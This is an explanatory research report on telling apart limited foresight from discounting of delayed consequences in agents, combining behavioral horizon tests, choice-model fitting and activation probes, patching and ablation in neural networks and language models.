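# Combining internal probes of represented future consequences with behavioral horizon tests

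## Why a short-sighted choice has more than one explanation

An agent is short-sighted, or myopic, when its choices neglect delayed consequences, meaning outcomes that arrive one or more steps after the choice. The agent may be a person, an animal, a game-playing program or a language model that carries out tasks for a user. Researchers usually study this behavior by offering the agent a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. If the agent is an artificial neural network, they can also look for traces of the later outcome in the numbers it computes while choosing. Combining the two kinds of evidence can help explain why an agent neglected a delayed consequence. It may not have predicted the consequence, or it may have predicted it but given it no weight. The choice may look the same in either case, but better information would help only if the agent had failed to predict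 the consequence.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses option A, a reward of 3 now, over option B, a reward of 10 after four steps. It may have done so because its lookahead, the computation of future states to choose the present move, is limited. If it computes only two steps ahead, it doesn't reach the reward of 10, so it values A at 3 and B at 0.

Discounting would also produce this choice. An agent that discounts multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight that falls with delay. In the standard exponential form, the weight of an outcome t steps away is γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.7, the weight after four steps is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The agent's calculation includes B's full value of 10, but discounting reduces it to about 2.4, so the agent chooses A for its value of 3.

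It takes several choices to tell these agents apart. If B's payoff rises to 20, the discounter values it at 4.8 and switches to B (the break-even payoff is about 12.5), while the two-step agent stays with A however large B's payoff is. Changing the delay also separates them. A payoff of 10 after three steps is worth 3.4 to the discounter, which takes it, but the two-step agent still does not. A behavioral horizon test is a set of choices like these, varied in delay and size of outcome. It estimates the agent's planning horizon, which is how many steps ahead consequences affect its choice.

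Now add an agent that computes all four steps correctly, counts everything within two steps at full value, and counts everything later as zero.

| Option B, against 3 now | Looks two steps ahead | Looks all the way, γ = 0.7 | Looks all the way, no weight after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 after two steps | B | B (worth 4.9) | B |
| 10 after three steps | A | B (worth 3.4) | A |
| 10 after four steps | A | A (worth 2.4) | A |
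| 20 after four steps | A | B (worth 4.8) | A |
| 1,000 after four steps | A | B (worth 240) | A |

The agent that looks two steps ahead and the agent with the two-step cutoff make the same choice in every row, and no change to the payoffs or delays would distinguish them, because both maximize the same sum. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much behavior can reveal about preferences. They write this sum with a discount function that equals 1 up to step n and 0 afterwards, and call it "bounded planning", a term for a limit on computation, although the formula describes a set of weights.

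Other researchers have described much the same rule either as a limit on what an agent foresees or as a limit on what it cares about. *Human irrationality* (2021) models a short-sighted person as someone who runs only h steps of the usual value calculation, and describes this as caring equally about rewards within h steps and not at all about later ones. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), an agent with a short planning horizon "can only see close rewards" and never realizes that a higher one exists. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, define a "constant horizon" agent as one that only cares about the next H steps. They give fixed-depth search in two-player games as a common example, although a program that searches this way has no information about what lies beyond that depth.

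The match holds for one-off choices like those in the table. In a longer sequence of moves, the agent with the cutoff could, in principle, use its knowledge of later steps to foresee its own changes of plan and guard against them. If it does not, the two agents still behave alike. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which waiting one more step always raises the reward a little, from 1/2 to 2/3 and so on. An agent with a horizon of two plans at every step to wait once and then collect, so it never collects anything. We cannot tell from this behavior whether the agent was unable to compute the endless delay or gave it no weight.

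### When poor forecasts look like impatience

The smooth pattern of the discounter is open to a similar doubt. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study an agent that is perfectly patient but has to estimate future payoffs from noisy mental simulations, with more noise the further away the payoff is. A sensible agent trusts a noisy estimate less and leans on its prior expectation instead. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, and the prior expectation is zero, the agent's average valuation of a payoff t steps away is the true payoff times

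D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt),

where α is the noise variance added per step divided by the variance of payoffs of that kind. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, which economists and psychologists often fit to human choices. With α at about 0.79 the weight after four steps is 0.24. Such an agent would on average value B at 2.4 when it pays 10 and at 4.8 when it pays 20, just as the impatient agent does, although it has no preference for early payment.

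Gabaix and Laibson compare a short-sighted choice to that of a driver who judges a distant pothole to be small and finds out too late that it is large. We would not infer from this that the driver didn't care about future impacts. They also cite experiments in which monkeys appeared to discount at 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the same timing was presented as foraging. Unlike a pure time preference, their account predicts that apparent impatience should shrink with experience in the domain and with more time to think, and that the agent should not want to bind its future self. Testing these predictions requires comparing choices across conditions, which a single set of choices would not allow.

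The same ambiguity arises with language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted a behavioral model that includes both causes to the choices of three language models in social dilemmas, games that set a player's own gain against a shared one. The behavioral model has a discount factor and, separately, a probability that the agent plans only one step ahead on a given decision. One-step planning gives exactly the same action values as full planning with a discount factor of zero, but a fixed discount factor cannot reproduce a mixture in which the agent plans ahead in some rounds and not in others. Abels and colleagues warn that, even with both parameters in the model, a low contribution to the common pot could reflect limited planning, discounting or little regard for the other player,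 and that these explanations can substitute for one another in the fit.

### Foresight limits and preference limits

An agent has a foresight limit when it neglects a delayed consequence because it does not compute or represent that consequence. It has a preference limit when it represents the consequence but gives it little or no weight because it comes late. In the worked example, the two-step agent has a foresight limit, while the agent with γ = 0.7 and the agent with the cutoff have preference limits. Gabaix and Laibson's patient forecaster fits these categories less neatly because it does represent the payoff, though poorly. Its short-sightedness is closer to a foresight limit because accurate information would remove it.

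A similar distinction appears in forum writing on AI safety. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) separates cognitive myopia, in which a model does not consider the future at all, from value myopia, in which it places no value on future states or rewards. Cognitive myopia corresponds to an extreme foresight limit and value myopia to an extreme preference limit. A reference entry on myopia by Dakara and abramdemski describes it generally as favoring immediate outcomes while disregarding later ones, without separating the two kinds.

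The post, which is mainly about training language models to predict text, gives the example of predicting the next move in the record of a chess game. Even a model scored only on that prediction probably has to work out how the opponent will reply several moves later. So a network can represent later events to improve a prediction, rather than to weigh them as consequences of its own choice.

The discount factor γ in a network's training code does not by itself show what the trained agent prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts economics, where the discount factor represents a person's willingness to trade present for future consumption, with reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward. There the discount factor also keeps endless sums of reward finite, and designers often treat it as a setting to tune. When γ is low, distant rewards have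 little effect on training, so the trained agent may well never compute them. Its short-sighted choices would then come from limited foresight rather than a preference for earlier rewards.

### Reading and changing a network's activations

The agent with the short lookahead and the agent with the cutoff differ only in what they compute, so it makes sense to look for the difference inside them. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes in those layers for a particular input.

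A probe is a small separate model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. For the A/B task, a researcher would run the network on many versions of the task, save the activations, and train a probe to predict B's eventual payoff. If the probe succeeds on versions it wasn't trained on, the payoff is decodable. The network must have to compute the payoff rather than read it in the prompt, because a probe could recover a printed number even if the network had no foresight. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of the activations, as among the simplest and most widely used tools of this kind.

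Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input and measures how the output changes. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes a version in which researchers run the network on a corrupted input and insert the activations from a clean input at one layer. If this restores the clean output, that layer has a causal effect on the output. In the A/B task, researchers could save the activations from a decision in which B yields 20, insert them into one in which B yields 10, and see whether the choice moves from A to B.

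Ablation removes or zeroes part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the result as a necessity score, which is the fraction of task performance the network loses when reference values replace a component's activations. They recommend comparing this score with the loss from ablating random components of the same size.

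Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to push its output one way. Researchers often obtain the direction by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from the average for a contrasting kind. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this with short-term and long-term answers in the language model Qwen3-32B, then asked the model to choose between money now and money later. Without steering, it chose the later sum in about 55% of cases. Strong steering at one layer raised this to 80% when directed toward the long term and lowered it to 36% when directed toward the short term. The prompts stated both sums and the delay, so the steering is very unlikely to have worked by supplying foresight the model lacked. Mráz and Shenk caution that their direction may represent related content, such as urgency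 or abstraction, as well as time.

### From "represented but neglected" to a preference limit

In the combined method, a behavioral test first identifies a neglected item, a decision in which the agent chose as if the delayed consequence did not exist. If a probe finds that consequence represented in the agent's activations during the decision, the proposed conclusion is that the agent had the information and its neglect is a preference limit. This conclusion follows only if the representation is real, it was available to the decision, and nothing but the delay explains the neglect.

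The representation is real if the network, rather than the probe, has worked out the consequence. A probe can score well by memorizing which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* mentions the usual safeguard, a control task with random labels. If the probe also does well on that task, its score comes from its own capacity to memorize. A probe can also miss information that the network uses. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that influenced the count, even though probes could only weakly decode the count from them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model's foresight is limited.

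Availability is harder to establish, because a network can hold decodable information that its output does not depend on. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could decode nesting depth in networks trained on nested brackets, but ablating the directions the probes found had almost no effect on behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model's activations into many small features and ablated some of them while the model answered true or false. Up to 27% of answers flipped when they ablated features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

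If an agent gives a consequence zero weight, ablating its representation of that consequence should leave the choice unchanged. The same should happen if the information never reaches the part of the network that decides. Ablation can't distinguish these two explanations, so evidence that the information is available to the decision process has to come from other decisions. Suppose that patching the represented payoff changes the choice when B's payoff arrives after two steps but not when it arrives after four. Then a route from representation to choice exists, at least if the network represents the payoff in the same way at both delays, and the delay becomes a serious candidate for explaining the difference.

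Discounting for delay is only one possible explanation of a short-sighted choice. Lattimore and Hutter note that exponential discounting can be justified by assuming the agent has a fixed chance of dying at each step. An agent that takes a reward of 3 now because it does not expect to be around for a later reward of 10 is responding to risk rather than to the delay itself. Other causes do not involve time at all, as when a chess network overrides its own solution. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered clusters in the activations of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They then offered the model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, under deadlines of one to five years that only the six-month option could meet. The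 model chose the ten-year option about half the time. The size of the reward made practically no difference, and the researchers traced the errors to the position of the options in the prompt. Someone who saw only the clusters and the choices might have concluded that the model preferred long waits.

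## Measuring how far ahead an agent's choices reach

A behavioral horizon test needs decisions in which the best near-term option differs from the best long-term option. If one option is better on both counts, far-sighted and short-sighted agents will both choose it, so the choice doesn't show how far ahead either agent looks. To build such decisions, an experimenter has to know the state space (the situations the agent can reach and the actions that connect them) and work out where each choice leads.

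### Building the decisions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, built decisions of this kind, which they call myopic traps, from question-answering tasks on a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking related entities. The agent starts at an entity in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. For each question, the researchers took a part of the graph with at least one path to the answer and listed every link the agent could follow first. They gave each link a local score for how promising it looks on its own, and estimated its long-term value from whether the agent could still reach the answer afterwards and in how many steps. A link is a trap if it has one of the best local scores but a substantially lower long-term value than an alternative. Every question also had to offer a link that was not a trap and still led to the answer, so that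 no agent failed because the task was impossible. The traps don't depend on how any particular agent behaves, so the same ones can test many agents.

The researchers then ran a language model (Llama 3.1 8B by default) on the traps with several procedures for selecting a link. Across three sets of questions, always taking the link with the best local score led to a trap on 55.6% of first steps. Beam search, which keeps the eight best-scoring partial paths, chose one on 71.9%. Simulating two steps ahead cut the rate to 23.6%, and a fuller search that carries the results of simulated paths back to the first choice cut it to 17.8%. The procedures performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the trap was forced. The first choice therefore determined the later outcome, as a horizon item requires.

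These rates reflect the selection procedures more than the language model. The single-step procedure compares only local scores by design, so it avoids a trap only when another link happens to score higher. A trap rate also doesn't measure the agent's horizon, which is how late a consequence can arrive before the agent starts to neglect it.

The experimenter can find that point by moving the decisive reward later, one step at a time. Wang and colleagues prove that a planner that simulates k steps can miss any reward placed at step k + 1. In their construction, the agent repeatedly chooses between a good action and a decoy. Neither gives any reward for k steps, after which the good action gives a reward of R. The planner values both actions at zero, and its tie-breaking rule makes it choose the decoy every time. In an episode of H steps, it loses at least R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋. A planner that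 looks two steps ahead would miss four rewards in an episode of 13 steps.

An agent that computes the whole path and discounts exponentially would still value the good action more, because even a heavily discounted reward is worth more than nothing. So decisions with no competing early reward can help distinguish short lookahead from ordinary discounting, though not from a preference that gives no weight to rewards beyond some point.

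*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* uses puzzles graded by the planning depth they require. People traced a path on their phones through a fully visible grid, collecting every gem without passing through the same point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always moving to the nearest gem. In others this led to a dead end, and the solver had to plan between two and eight gems ahead. Deeper puzzles are also likely to have more paths to compare, so failure on them could reflect the amount of search rather than its depth. An experimenter can reduce this problem by keeping the number of options similar at every delay.

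### Varying delay and payoff, with two controls

Delay and payoff size should vary independently. If the largest rewards always come last, an agent might wait for them either because they are large or because it has a long horizon. A simple design offers payoffs of 10, 20 and 100 at each of two, three and four steps, always against an immediate payoff of 3. The large payoffs are especially informative because, as in the earlier worked example, they distinguish an exponential discounter from an agent with a two-step cutoff.

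Each item also needs a control version in which the same consequence arrives immediately. If B gives 10 now and the agent still takes 3, it may not value the reward or may have misunderstood the task, so its refusal to wait for 10 is not evidence about its horizon. Similarly, if the delayed outcome is the loss of a user's files, the control should offer an action that deletes the files immediately, rather than one that causes some other harm.

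The other control keeps the delay but states the consequence in the prompt, for instance by telling the agent that B leads to a payoff of 10 after four steps. If the agent switches to B, it can act on the consequence once told about it, which suggests that a foresight limit explains its original choice. If it still takes A, lack of foresight is no longer a sufficient explanation and a preference limit becomes more likely, though the agent may also have disbelieved the statement or failed to use it.

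Stating a consequence can also act as a hint that it matters. Experimenters can reduce this effect by describing both options' outcomes in the same format and by including items whose late reward is too small to be worth the wait. An agent that switches to B on those items too is probably following the hint. The stated version is only a behavioral control, so researchers still have to test the probe on the version in which the agent must work out the consequence itself.

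### Fitting depth and discount together

The next step is to fit a choice model, a formula that predicts how often the agent will choose each option. In a simple version, the value of an option is the discounted sum of its rewards up to a depth d:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵈr_d

where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward after one step. The probability of choosing B then follows the softmax rule, which for two options is

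P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_B − V_A))).

The parameter β measures how consistently the agent takes the option it values more. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at high β it almost always takes the higher-valued one.

For each combination of d, γ and β, the model gives a probability for every choice the agent made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and researchers usually work with its logarithm, which is closer to zero when the fit is better. The estimates are the values of d and γ that maximize the likelihood.

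In an invented example, an agent faces four items ten times each. The two candidate explanations for its choices are a depth of two steps with γ = 0.7 and β = 1, and a depth of four steps with γ = 0.6 and β = 3.5.

| Option B, against 3 now | Times the agent chose B, out of 10 | P(B) if d = 2 | P(B) if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 after two steps | 9 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 10 after three steps | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
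| 20 after four steps | 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 100 after three steps | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

On the first three rows the candidates fit equally well, with a log-likelihood of −10.3 each, so the agent could have a short horizon or could look four steps ahead and discount steeply. The last row separates them because the four-step candidate predicts that the agent will almost always wait for 100. Its total falls to about −661, while the two-step candidate's total is −10.8.

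Changing γ does not make the longer horizon fit the choices well. A discounter must have γ above 0.55 to prefer 10 after two steps to 3 now, but below 0.31 to prefer 3 now to 100 after three steps. Even with the best γ and β, a depth of three or more steps gives a log-likelihood of only about −23, compared with −27.7 for choosing at random.

The fitted value, d = 2, means that the agent's choices depend on consequences up to two steps ahead. This estimate is equally compatible with an agent that can't foresee later consequences and one that foresees them but doesn't care about them.

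### Checking the method on simulated agents

Before testing a real agent, researchers can check whether they can estimate d and γ from the planned items. In this check, called parameter recovery, they simulate agents with known parameters, generate each agent's choices on the items, fit the model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. If they had planned only the first three items above, they would find some four-step agents estimated as two-step agents, and could add the fourth item before collecting any data.

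Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) ran this kind of check for a trust game in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. The model of each player includes a planning horizon of 0, 2 or 7 further rounds, a degree of guilt about coming out ahead, and a level of reasoning about the other player's thoughts. The choice rule is softmax, as above.

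The fits recovered guilt very reliably. The worst errors involved investors with a horizon of 7, whom the method often classified as having a horizon of 2 when the trustee was short-sighted. Planning further ahead does not help an investor with such a partner, so the two kinds of investor make similar choices. A horizon test can therefore underestimate an agent's horizon because the environment does not reward a longer one.

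Recovery can also fail at long horizons because the predicted choices stop changing. A later trust-game study, *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, allows only horizons of one to four rounds because behavior changed little beyond that in its validation work. An estimate of four is therefore best read as "at least four".

Good recovery shows only that the method works when the agent resembles the model. It is therefore worth also simulating agents that don't, such as the patient agent with noisy forecasts from the previous section, to see what values of d and γ the fit assigns to them. The fit would probably make that agent look like a discounter.

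### Planning depth in people

Hula and colleagues also used the trust-game model to compare groups of people, applying it to 195 pairs of players in which all the investors were healthy. Investors had shorter estimated horizons when the trustee had borderline personality disorder or came from a group of lower socio-economic status than when the trustee was an anonymous member of the main control group. The recovery test suggests two possible explanations. An erratic partner may have led investors to plan less, or investors may have planned just as far ahead but had no opportunity to show it. Hula and colleagues mention the first possibility and advise caution about inferring horizons from two-player games.

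They also fixed the discount factor at 1, so any impatience would show up as a shorter estimated horizon. They describe a short horizon as capturing "cognitive limitations or impulsive behaviour", which covers both limited foresight and a preference for sooner rewards. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* has the same ambiguity. It reports that adults who had taken part in an early childhood program planned further ahead in the trust game. Its model computes values up to the horizon and assigns default values, rather than zero, to later rounds. This seems more realistic for an agent that knows the game will continue, but it makes the estimated horizon depend partly on the choice of defaults.

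Board games allow deeper planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of four-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board, with about 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions. The model scores a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row, then searches the most promising continuations. It sometimes misses a feature, as an inattentive player would. The researchers fitted the model to each player's moves and defined planning depth as the length, in plies (single moves by either player), of the best line of play in the resulting search tree.

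Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, and their playing strength rose by a total of 90 Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. The researchers attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. A player who overlooks a threat two moves away can seem short-sighted despite searching far enough, so a horizon test based on a model without a parameter for lapses might underestimate the player's horizon.

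Van Opheusden and colleagues checked their measure by limiting the time for each move to 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Estimated depth increased with the time allowed, as expected if the measure reflects how much players compute. In another experiment, they selected positions where a player's choice would reveal the most about the model's parameters. The same approach would work for a horizon test, with delays and payoffs chosen so that the candidate agents' choices differ as much as possible.

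The estimated depths, mostly between 4 and 6, are less certain than the changes in depth. They are higher than the depths players report and some earlier estimates. The main model stops searching at random, often after further search no longer affects its decision. The estimates fell when van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once its choice was unlikely to change. Players' choices alone could not determine exactly when the model should stop, but the increase in depth with practice held for a range of stopping rules. The estimated depths may also be specific to familiar games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents expert play with a version of this model that searches to a depth of about 5, and contrasts it with a simpler model of how people approach games they have not played before.

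Some patterns of choice can reveal foresight directly. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider people who walk through a small town to find a place to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the store. Both discount hyperbolically, so a donut tempts them most when it is close, but only Beth predicts that she would give in, which would explain her detour.

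Evans and colleagues use the routes a person takes to assign probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting. In one example, an agent chooses donuts twice and the cafe once. Their method gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe overall, whereas a method that ignores changes of mind infers a preference for donuts. A false belief can also explain a route. If the route passes a closed noodle shop, the person may have taken it because they thought the shop was open. Evans and colleagues note that a few actions often fit several explanations, and that human judges also recognize this ambiguity.

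### What choices can identify in principle

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function, the numbers that describe what it wants, from its behavior. Its identification results show which ambiguities would remain even with unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyze agents that choose with softmax-like noise and have a known discount factor. They suppose that an observer knows the agent's policy, meaning the probability π(a|s) that it takes action a in each state s. They show that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

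f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

produces exactly this policy. Here λ is the amount of noise and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may follow. The function v turns out to be the value of each state to the agent, and the observed policy places no restriction on it.

With ten states and three actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so ten quantities remain free. If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just λ log π(a|s), and every state is worth the same, so the agent has no reason to consider the future. Any single policy in a single environment could therefore belong to an agent that responds only to immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that many existing methods implicitly make this assumption.

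Further observations remove most of the ambiguity. An observer who sees behavior produced by the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover that reward up to an added constant. A horizon test uses the same idea by changing the delays and keeping the payoffs fixed. The experimenter sets the payoffs, which helps, but the agent may not value them as intended, so the version with an immediate consequence is important.

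The result about two discount factors assumes that the observer knows them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study agents that share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. For the noisy agents they analyze, assuming the wrong discount factors either leaves no reward that explains the behavior or produces one that explains it perfectly but may be false. In their experiments with more than two agents, few combinations of discount factors were compatible with any reward, so the reward and the discount factors could both be identified in practice. This approach requires that the agents actually share a reward, which would be hard to establish for, say, language models from different companies.

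Non-exponential discounting makes inference harder. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + t) and is deciding whether to buy a gym membership. Buying costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit one step later is 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent doesn't exercise. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals. For other kinds, Skalse and Abate show that behavior generally does not reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. The two-step cutoff is a special case of their analysis.

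Asking the agent to choose again as the reward gets closer can reveal a preference reversal, but a reversal does not establish that the agent prefers early rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) describes hyperbolic discounting as the best response to a constant but unknown risk that the reward will disappear. The agent should lower its estimate of that risk the longer the reward remains. Schultheis and colleagues also show how to estimate a discount function from a sequence of decisions, and they test the method on simulated problems. This estimate describes how the agent weights delayed rewards, but not whether impatience or risk is responsible.

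### Which assumptions fail for language-model agents

Most of these methods assume that the agent has one reward function, but a language model's apparent goals can change with the prompt, and it may not value points in a game at all. An experimenter can keep the instructions fixed and repeat the immediate-consequence control for each new prompt, but the measured horizon may apply only to the instructions tested.

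The softmax rule assumes that errors depend on how close the options are in value, but language models also respond to the order and wording of options. In the earlier choice between $20,000 and a larger sum, for example, position in the prompt caused many of the errors. Such a bias could look like discounting in a fit, so the options should appear equally often in each position and have neutral labels. Each item should also start a new conversation, because earlier answers left in the prompt could influence later choices.

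It is also doubtful that planning depth is fixed. A model may plan ahead on some items and not on others, or look further when it has room to write out its reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) fits models to the search trees that language models write out in four-in-a-row. For a horizon test, it would be sensible to fix the reasoning length and estimate d separately for each length.

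A language model can also make a far-sighted choice without lookahead. It may have learned which first move works from a similar puzzle in training. New items with unfamiliar names and layouts make this less likely. But the model could still have learned a general rule, such as avoiding corners, that gives the right answer without computing the consequence. The choice would then pass the horizon test, though a probe might find no representation of the outcome.

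An agent often consists of a language model and a program that decides how to use it. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, changing the search procedure while keeping the same model reduced the rate of trap selection from 55.6% to 17.8%. The measured horizon therefore belongs to the combined system, and a short one could be due to a program that never queries the model about later steps. Researchers comparing the horizon with the model's activations should either let the model make the choice itself or record the program's exact queries.

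## Building a probe for a delayed consequence

After a behavioral test finds items on which the agent neglects a consequence, a researcher can use a probe to look for that consequence in the agent's activations. What the probe detects depends on its labels, so the researcher first has to decide which fact about the future the labels should describe.

### Choosing what to predict

Suppose that option A gives a reward of 3 now but a loss of 10 after four steps, because it leads into a room whose door then locks. Option B gives a reward of 0. An agent that looks two steps ahead takes A. An agent that computes all four steps but discounts at γ = 0.7 also takes A, because the discounted loss is only 2.4, less than the gain of 3. A third agent may foresee the locked door without treating it as a loss.

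A probe could predict the agent's next moves, the state it will be in after four steps, or how bad that state is. The table shows which of these should be decodable in each agent.

| Target of the probe | Looks two steps ahead | Foresees the loss and discounts it | Foresees the locked door, but not as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's next two moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the door will lock | No | Yes | Yes |
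| How much A will cost | No | Yes | No |

Moves are the easiest target to label, because they are already in the agent's record. Researchers have trained probes on the future moves of chess and Sokoban networks, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a language model's later actions. But all three agents in the table plan to enter the room, so decoding that plan doesn't distinguish them. Future moves can also be predictable without lookahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning.

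Labels from the agent's intended plan can also miss the consequence the agent neglected. The two-step agent plans to enter the room and collect 3, and the locked door is not part of that plan. In a game, the neglected consequence is often the opponent's reply. The labels should therefore come from the environment. The researcher takes the option the agent chose, runs the environment forward in a simulator, and records what happens, including when it is bad for the agent. This is simplest when the loss follows no matter what the agent does next. If the agent could still escape, the label depends on its later choices, and the researcher has to state whether the label assumes the best later play or the agent's own.

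In the worked example at the start of the report, the neglected reward belonged to B, the option the agent rejected. Consequences of rejected options may be harder to decode. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave the language model Gemma-4-31B-it written rules describing a small branching graph with rewards at the ends, and asked it to answer only A or B. In the final version of the experiment, a probe identified the chosen branch's continuation 75.6% of the time. It identified the rejected branch's continuation 52.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two figures come from different sets of items, and Sion treats the difference as a hypothesis. Still, the difference is a good reason to build items in which the loss follows from the option the agent takes.

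The loss must also vary while the choice stays the same. If A always leads to a loss and B never does, a probe can predict the loss by detecting the choice, which Sion could decode with 97–100% accuracy. An earlier version of the experiment had a similar flaw because it had only two candidate states at the relevant depth, one on each branch. A probe could therefore find the rejected state by recognizing the chosen one and picking the other. This indirect method was right on both members of a matched pair 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a probe trained to find the rejected state directly. To avoid this problem, the locked-door example needs many items where the agent takes A, with the door locking in only half of them.

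It is also easy to leave the answer in the prompt by accident. Sion first planned to decode the last state of the rejected branch, but in all 300 pilot graphs this state had the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program could have found it every time by looking for the smallest number.

### What a value label adds

A network can represent an event without marking it as good or bad, so a researcher who has decoded the locked door may also want to look for a sign of its value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such signs in models solving reasoning problems. They defined the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model would go on to finish it correctly. Their probe, a small two-layer network, learned to make its final prediction match the actual result and its successive predictions agree with each other.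 The disagreement between two successive predictions is the prediction error

δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁),

where V(sₜ) is the estimated value after step t. With γ = 1, a mistake that lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 produces an error of −0.6.

The researchers then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. Fewer than 1% of a layer's activations predicted success about as well as the full set, and the researchers called these "value neurons". They then trained a second probe on the prediction errors and found a similarly small set of "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. One of the model's dopamine neurons peaked when the model found a key step in a problem and dipped when it made a logical error.

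To test whether the value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed random neurons. Recall of facts hardly changed when they zeroed value neurons in one of these layers. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. Zeroing neurons selected by a standard pruning method that favors large activations also reduced accuracy, though only to 65.8%.

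The value neurons predicted success only modestly well, with an average AUC of 0.67 before the model began its answer. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Question length alone gave an AUC of 0.62, and for one of the four models it predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Some of the apparent value signal could therefore be an estimate of difficulty from simple features of the question.

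These labels also measure whether the model will succeed, which differs from what it prefers. For a horizon test, the natural label is the size of the delayed loss, but a discounting network might store only the discounted loss of 2.4. A probe trained to predict the full 10 could then fail even though the agent predicted the loss. Training separate probes for the event and its value is therefore worthwhile. If the locked door can be decoded but its value cannot, the next step is to examine items where the door locks immediately. A value signal that appears there and fades with delay is consistent with a preference limit. If there is no value signal even for an immediate lock, the agent may not assign the lock a negative value.

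Prediction errors could add information about timing. An agent that counted the loss when it chose A should show no negative error when the door locks. An agent that looks only two steps ahead should show a sharp negative error when the loss comes within two steps. An agent that foresees the loss but gives no weight to anything more than two steps away should show the same error, because its value estimate changes at the same moment. Only the probe for the event can distinguish those two agents.

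### Training and calibrating the probe

The researcher next divides the items into training and test sets. No board or scenario should appear in both, even in a slightly different form, because the probe could memorize its outcome. Some of Sion's probes scored 80–93% on the graphs they had trained on but only 24–31% on new ones, where chance was about 17%. Sion made 16 variants of each graph and kept all of them in the same set. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did the same with the states of a grid world.

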